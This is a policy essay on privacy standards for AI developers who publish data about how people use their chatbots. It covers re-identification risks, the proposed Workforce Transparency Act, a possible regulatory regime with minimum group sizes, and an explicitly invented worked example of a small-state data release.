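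The tally also overrepresents failures found by outsiders. An organization that catches a dangerous file before release seldom announces it, as the Census Bureau's unpublished survey of adolescents illustrates. The Census Bureau's own staff carried out the largest known re-identification of published data, using the 2010 census tables. And someone who uses a file to expose a neighbor or blackmail a stranger probably won't report it. Outsiders find most of the failures that become public, but nobody knows how many never become public.

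### What a penalty can and can't undo

None of the penalties in the table recovered a file that had spread. AOL withdrew its searches within days and Australia's health department acted on the day it was warned, but copies were already circulating. The FTC could order Avast to delete its data, but could not use that order to make the more than 100 buyers delete theirs. Deletion is realistic only when the holder knows everyone who has a copy, as IES does with its licensees.

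Penalties can still deter later releases. The threat of a large judgment stopped Netflix from publishing a second file with users' ages and ZIP codes, which would have been considerably more dangerous than the first. Researchers lost a useful dataset as a result. After AOL released its users' search logs, search companies published very little data of that kind.

All this favors checking data before release over punishing mistakes afterward, but checks before release have a poor record too. AOL barely checked its data. Netflix, the edX team and the Australian health department took deliberate precautions, but these failed against methods that were mostly simple and required few resources.

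None of these publishers is known to have had independent experts try to identify people in the file before posting it, as Anthropic did with the Imperial College team. In Australia, the Melbourne team's warning came six weeks after publication. The team needed only the file and the department's description of its encryption, both of which the department could have provided before the release.

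## Whether AI developers should be bound by a standard, and in what form

The Imperial College team tested Anthropic's August release at Anthropic's invitation, and no known law requires developers to invite outside testers. Under a mandatory release standard, developers would no longer choose whether to do so or what minimum group size to use. The main risk is that they would respond by publishing less.

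### The case for a mandate

For the August pilot, Anthropic signed contracts that limited its review of the outside groups' work to four matters: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish findings that embarrassed the company. Ruth, the Nebraska vet, had no similar protection from Anthropic's interest in publishing. The team that decided what was safe to share also ran the program and naturally wanted it to succeed.

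Ruth can't check that decision, because she doesn't know whether the sample included her conversation and the published files don't show it. Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that its tool's mistakes in sorting conversations are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

Independent data can show whether a company's findings about its users are plausible, but not whether its privacy protections worked, because that takes access to the accounts behind each figure. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, a public platform built by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions. It combines 24,521 conversations that about 5,000 people agreed to share, covering 52 models. Anka Reuel, who co-leads it, complains that company reports have "no independent source to corroborate"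 them. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is much larger, with a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 volunteers in the United States, and it publishes only totals.

A common minimum would also stop developers from competing to publish finer detail. Google's first report on AI use, in July 2026, drew on 15 million conversations from more than 150 countries (Nordqvist 2026, *What Google's new AI study tells us*). In October OpenAI divided Americans' use of ChatGPT at work among 165 job tasks (Rijo 2026, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*). Finer tables attract researchers, reporters and legislators, so a company that holds back loses some influence. There is no direct evidence that rivalry drove any of these decisions, and a larger sample can make a release safer by putting more people behind each figure. But even without competition, a legal minimum would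 stop a company from quietly lowering its own.

The case for a mandate is weaker for tables than for transcripts. Li and Lermen's team each identified people from published interviews, but no developer's table or cluster summary is publicly known to have exposed a user, so a mandate for tables would mostly be a precaution.

### Developers might publish less

Anthropic already found its pilot slow and expensive. Its partners could not refine their questions on Claude data because a new privacy review each time would have made the studies infeasible. Further legal steps would probably end some projects of this kind. Anthropic warns in its appendix that sharing nothing "leaves the world navigating this technological change blind".

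Lawmakers could make a standard less likely to discourage publication by matching the checks to the risk. A table of broad tasks with thousands of people in every cell might need only a short public record, while a set of transcripts would need outside testing. They could also require each large developer to publish one basic table a year, so that none could comply by publishing nothing. Clear rules may encourage publication, since hospitals mostly prefer Safe Harbor's fixed list to an expert's judgment. But a basic table would not replace studies like METR's. Those would remain voluntary, and a strict standard would probably mean fewer of them.

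### Minimums can hide rare but serious uses

The uses of AI that matter most to safety are often rare. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that using Claude might leave people with less control over their own beliefs and decisions. If one kind of harm appeared in one conversation in 10,000, that sample would contain about 150 cases, probably enough to meet a minimum of 100 people. A sample of 250,000, the size of each August study, would contain about 25, so the harm would be left out of the results.

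Researchers can still report many rare uses under a minimum group size by drawing a larger sample or dropping an unnecessary breakdown. Companies already publish totals for some of the most serious misuse. Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, in the second half of 2025. It also analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking and sorted them by technique. A minimum of 100 would allow both totals if each covered enough separate people, but it would block a breakdown by town.

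A use that only a dozen people in the country attempt would still fail the standard. The developer could report it confidentially to a regulator or, if the use was dangerous enough, describe it under an exemption for single accounts.

### A fixed number ages

A minimum group size that keeps a neighbor with a spreadsheet from identifying someone may not stop an AI agent that can search the web for a few dollars. Minimums written into law also tend to go unchanged, as HIPAA's minimum of 20,000 people has.

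A legislature could let a regulator set the minimum group size and require a review every two years, based on the results of recent attacks. Meeting the minimum should not excuse a company that knows a release identifies someone. HIPAA has a similar condition, which discourages hospitals from testing their files. An AI standard could avoid this by exempting companies from penalties for weaknesses they find and fix before publication.

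Anyone who downloads a release can keep it, so data released in 2026 has to withstand the attacks possible in 2036. The first minimum group size should therefore be larger than current attacks seem to require.

### Privacy can excuse selective reporting

Companies leave much out of their reports, and only some of it for privacy. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT excluded business customers, users who had not logged in, people under 18, and deleted or banned accounts. Some of these exclusions protect people, but together they also remove children and people who abuse the service, two groups policymakers particularly want to know about.

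The AI Observatory found that Anthropic's method would drop 48% of the independent conversations it had collected. The filter responsible selects conversations about work, so the 48% does not measure data lost to privacy rules, and lowering a minimum group size would not bring back any of those conversations.

Even a well-documented removal can mislead readers. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), the Stanford group's paper from the August pilot, states that Anthropic removed some conversations, fewer than 5%, for not complying with its usage policies. Anthropic says it shared the vast majority of results describing misuse and cut only those that showed how people had got around its safeguards. A reader of the paper alone would think misuse was missing from the data, when most of it is there.

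A standard should require developers to give a reason for everything they withhold from the data they publish. They could publicly label each omission with its reason (privacy, safety, poor quality or outside the study's scope) and report the share of conversations affected. An inspector could then check whether the items marked "privacy" fell below the minimum group size. Anthropic already gave its partners a brief reason for each cluster it changed, so the work is manageable.

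Common categories would help too. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares three companies' methods. Anthropic sorts conversations into individual tasks from the Labor Department's catalog of occupations, Microsoft uses the catalog's broader activities, and OpenAI reports at an even broader level and adds 24 categories of its own. A reader therefore can't spot a gap in one company's data by looking at another's. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the economic researcher Carol Rogers asked at a Senate hearing in July 2026 for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples".

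### The Workforce Transparency Act

The bill in the U.S. Congress that comes closest to a mandate, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476), would make reporting voluntary. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, introduced it on April 30. Under the bill, AI companies and their large customers could send the Labor Department totals showing how people use AI, broken down by broad task, state or metropolitan area, adult age range and period. The department would combine the companies' figures in a public database, working through the Bureau of Labor Statistics and with the Census Bureau.

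Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters. This commits them to little, because participation would be voluntary and agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. Still, their support suggests that large developers accept some federal role in collecting coarse figures.

The bill has useful privacy features but serious gaps as a release standard. Its broad task categories, which the department would set after public comment, keep the groups large. Staff at the two statistical agencies know how to protect tables, and the bill forbids companies to submit information that anyone could reasonably link to a person.

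It would cover only what companies send to the department, which leaves out OpenAI's Signals, Anthropic's Economic Index and any published transcripts. It sets no minimum group size. Its definition of aggregated data requires totals "across users, accounts, interactions, or customers". Because of the word "or", fifty conversations by Ruth alone would meet that part of the test. The data must also not reasonably permit identification, which would probably exclude her total, but the company would make that judgment first.

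The Secretary of Labor would have 180 days after enactment to issue guidance and regulations. The guidance would list acceptable privacy methods but would not be binding. The regulations would have to clarify how far companies must aggregate their data, and could therefore set a minimum group size. *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), a summary of the bill from Warner's office, makes companies' duty to apply privacy techniques sound firmer than it is, because it omits that those techniques are the ones in the non-binding guidance.

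Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. The Secretary could ask a court for an order only if a company knowingly and willfully misrepresented its data, so the Secretary could not seek one against a company that accurately reported a table exposing Ruth. The bill sets no fines and provides for no inspections.

The public database could not show which company supplied which figures, and nobody could obtain the submissions under the Freedom of Information Act. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they also stop outsiders from comparing what a company told the government with what it published. If only two companies took part, each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn the other's. The department would need something like the Census Bureau's p-percent rule to prevent that.

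A competing bill from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper would add questions about AI to federal surveys and encourage companies to share data on their own adoption of it. Surveys would avoid most of the privacy problem because workers choose what to tell the government. But people may misremember how they use AI, and a survey would miss most uses they are ashamed of.

### A possible regime

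No government is known to have proposed the regime below. Many of its parts come from existing rules, and others are new.

| Part | Rule | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Companies whose AI systems have over a million monthly users, for any user data they publish or give others to publish | S. 4476 defines AI providers; the size limit is new |
| Duty to publish | One table a year of broad tasks by state | S. 4476 lists similar data but makes sharing it voluntary |
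| Unit | Distinct people, each counted once per figure | Europe's rule for Google's search data counts signed-in users |
| Counts | At least 11 people, or 100 for sensitive subjects | Medicare uses 11; the higher legal minimum is new |
| Summaries | At least 100 people, with each specific detail true of at least 11 | Anthropic sets minimums for clusters; the rule on details is new |
| Transcripts | The person approves the finished text | Consent is common; this form of it is new |
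| Log | A public record of every release and omission | European regulators publish drug companies' anonymization reports; a running log is new |
| Signatory | A named officer approves the final file | Census Bureau and European drug regulators |
| Outside testing | Testers try to identify people before release | Anthropic and Imperial College; letting the regulator choose the testers is new |
| Regulator | The Federal Trade Commission, with statisticians' help | The FTC already polices false promises; the partnership is new |
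| Sanctions | Corrections, fines and a period of prior approval | Fines and corrections exist; prior approval for AI data is new |
| Reports on misuse | A limited exemption for single accounts | Companies publish these reports now; a legal exemption is new |

A standard that binds only developers would miss some revealing datasets. One of these, *sharetrawl*, was compiled by an outsider and holds 244,484 conversations that users of nine services had shared by public link. The compiler updates it weekly and invites visitors to paste in more links. Extending the standard to everyone who republishes a chat would also bind journalists and academics, and would be harder to defend under the First Amendment. A narrower rule could require developers to keep shared links out of search engines unless the user chooses otherwise, but it would not affect links that are already public.

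Counting people is harder than counting accounts. A developer could count accounts that share a payment card or phone number as one person. It could also exclude new accounts that show no sign of belonging to a separate person, which would undercount some real groups but make Annamalai and colleagues' attack harder to carry out.

The minimum of 11 comes from Medicare, whose researchers work under agreements with the government, so it is a low starting point for data that anyone can download. Sensitive subjects would therefore need 100 people. The list of sensitive subjects could begin with health, religion, sexuality and immigration status, and should include divorce and debt. No minimum protects people who are in danger because they belong to a group, so the regulator should refuse any table of immigration questions for areas smaller than a state. A developer could add noise to counts instead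 of applying the minimums if the regulator set a limit on its privacy budget, ε, for each person across all its releases.

Cluster summaries need a rule about wording as well as size. If a summary mentions owners who inherited a business from a parent-in-law, at least 11 people in the cluster should have done so. Google's Urania does something similar by giving its summarizer only keywords whose counts are still high enough after random noise is added. Companies that let a model write freely could have another model count how many members each detail fits, but people would have to check a sample of its answers.

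To release a transcript, the developer would need the user's approval of the finished text and would have to remove details about other people. These requirements would make large collections of transcripts expensive to release, which seems reasonable given how easily Li and Lermen's team identified people.

Each log entry would give the dates, the number of people covered, the categories, the minimums and the reason for every omission. The developer would keep a private record of the exact counts it withheld, so that its staff could check whether a new table would reveal any of them. Because the log would be public, one company could also check its tables against another's.

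The signatory for a release would work outside the team that wanted to publish it. Like the Census Bureau's disclosure avoidance officers, the signatory would confirm that the final file matched the approved version. Outside testers would try to identify people in summaries, transcripts and detailed tables. The company would check their guesses against its account records and give the results to the regulator, but not to the testers, who would otherwise learn which people they had correctly identified.

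The FTC is the most plausible American regulator, given its case against Avast. It would need to borrow statisticians, perhaps from the Census Bureau. They should advise on methods and not investigate companies, since businesses might answer census forms less frankly if the Bureau also enforced rules against them.

Inspections would create a danger by giving government staff a reason to enter systems full of private conversations. Inspectors should work on the developer's premises, count the accounts behind a figure and take away only the total. They would normally not need to read any messages. To check summaries, they might have to read the short answers that the clustering tool produced, so the law would have to bar any other use of what they saw, as Title 13 does for census forms.

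Sanctions should depend on the company's conduct. A company that found its own mistake, reported it quickly and withdrew the file might only have to issue a correction. One that ignored the minimum group size would pay a fine based on the number of people in the release, capped so that it did not discourage the large samples needed to study rare uses. After repeated breaches, a company would need the regulator's advance approval for every release for a year. Most of the regulator's effort would still have to go into checks before publication.

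### Reports on single accounts

A minimum group size would prohibit the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish when they catch someone misusing their systems. Their main finding is often a link between a user and outside events. For its February 2026 report, OpenAI searched public sources and found online activity consistent with what a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had described. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) noted that someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from an email address used to register a ChatGPT account.

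The public benefits from detailed reports of misuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered operations it disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026, including cyberattacks, state surveillance and weapons work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Security staff elsewhere can use such details to recognize the same attackers. A rule that allowed only totals, like those in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, would remove much of that value.

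Exempting every banned account from the standard would go too far, because bans can be mistaken and the person using an account may not own it. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. In its September report, Anthropic (2026) described a politically motivated hacker who used stolen API keys, the codes that let software use Claude at the key owner's expense. A careless description of the account could expose the key's owner.

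An exemption could therefore apply only when the report warns the public of a serious danger or helps others defend against it. The company would have to wait to publish until any appeal was over, unless the danger was immediate. The company would leave out every personal detail that the warning didn't need and protect victims, coworkers and the owners of stolen accounts. A signatory from outside the investigating team would approve the report, and the company would log it.

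The exemption should cover any serious danger, including harm that a chatbot did to a user, provided the user or their family agreed. If it covered only misuse, companies could describe in detail the customers who misused their products but not their own failures, and the rule would be easier to challenge under the First Amendment.

Ruth's privacy would be safe under these terms. She asked whether she had to tell a buyer about her tremor, and a reviewer might misread that as planning fraud and close her account. But publishing her story would not protect anyone from a serious danger, so the exemption would not apply.

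### One release under these rules

Suppose a developer samples 100,000 American users for October 2026 and wants to publish how many people in each state used its chatbot for each of 165 job tasks. These figures are invented. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 of the country's roughly 340 million people, so the sample would include about 170 Wyoming users. Even if each used the chatbot for ten tasks, the average task would have about ten people, fewer than the minimum of 11. The table would be mostly blank for small states.

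Here are the true counts for four tasks in three neighboring states. One person can appear in several rows.

| Task | Nebraska | South Dakota | Wyoming | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 312 | 148 | 91 | 551 |
| Treating animals | 14 | 9 | 6 | 29 |
| Valuing a business for sale | 23 | 17 | 4 | 44 |
| Working with an illness | 52 | 31 | 22 | 105 |

The developer first had to count people rather than accounts. In Nebraska, 19 accounts had asked about treating animals, but six used the same payment card and counted as one person, leaving 14 people. In Wyoming, the four people who asked about valuing a business had 61 conversations between them, so a minimum of 50 conversations would have allowed the developer to release that figure.

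This is what the public would see:

| Task | Nebraska | South Dakota | Wyoming | Three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 312 | 148 | 91 | 551 |
| Treating animals | 14 | 15 with Wyoming | Merged | 29 |
| Valuing a business for sale | 23 | 17 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Working with an illness | Merged | Merged | Merged | 105 |

The developer publishes the letters row unchanged. South Dakota and Wyoming each have too few people for a separate figure on treating animals, so the developer combines them. Illness is a sensitive subject and requires at least 100 people, so the developer publishes only the total for all three states.

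The developer also wants to merge the two smaller states' figures for valuing a business, which would give 21. But it finds in its log that it has already published South Dakota's 17 from the same sample, in a report on small firms there. Anyone could subtract 17 from 21 and learn that Wyoming had four. It therefore blanks Wyoming and withholds the three-state total. It also blanks Montana's figure of 19, because a reader could otherwise work out Wyoming's by subtracting every other state's figure from the national total. The reader can then learn only that Wyoming and Montana have 23 people between them.

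The signatory refuses a request to divide the illness total by occupation. The sample includes 12 vets in the three states, and all 12 asked about working with an illness. Twelve is above the ordinary minimum but far below 100, and a rancher who learned that Ruth was in the sample would know that she was ill.

The developer also wants to publish a summary of a cluster of 140 people across the country who are selling a business because of ill health. The draft mentions owners who treat cattle, owners who live two hours from a neurologist, and owners who took over from a father-in-law. Only three people fit the last description, so the developer deletes it. The other two details fit 12 and 15 people, which meets the minimum group size. But the outside testers combine them, search the websites of rural practices and produce a list of six vets that includes Ruth. Six candidates are too few for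 a health matter, so the developer removes both details and reports only that owners of small businesses ask how to sell after becoming ill.

Finally, the developer wants to print Ruth's message as an illustration. The signatory refuses because Ruth has not read or approved the text, and the team publishes the summary without it.

The log entry records the month, the number of people (100,000), the minimums of 11 and 100, the merged and withheld cells, and the testers' result. If an inspector later found that the company had counted the six linked Nebraska accounts separately, a fine of $10 per person would come to $1 million before any cap.
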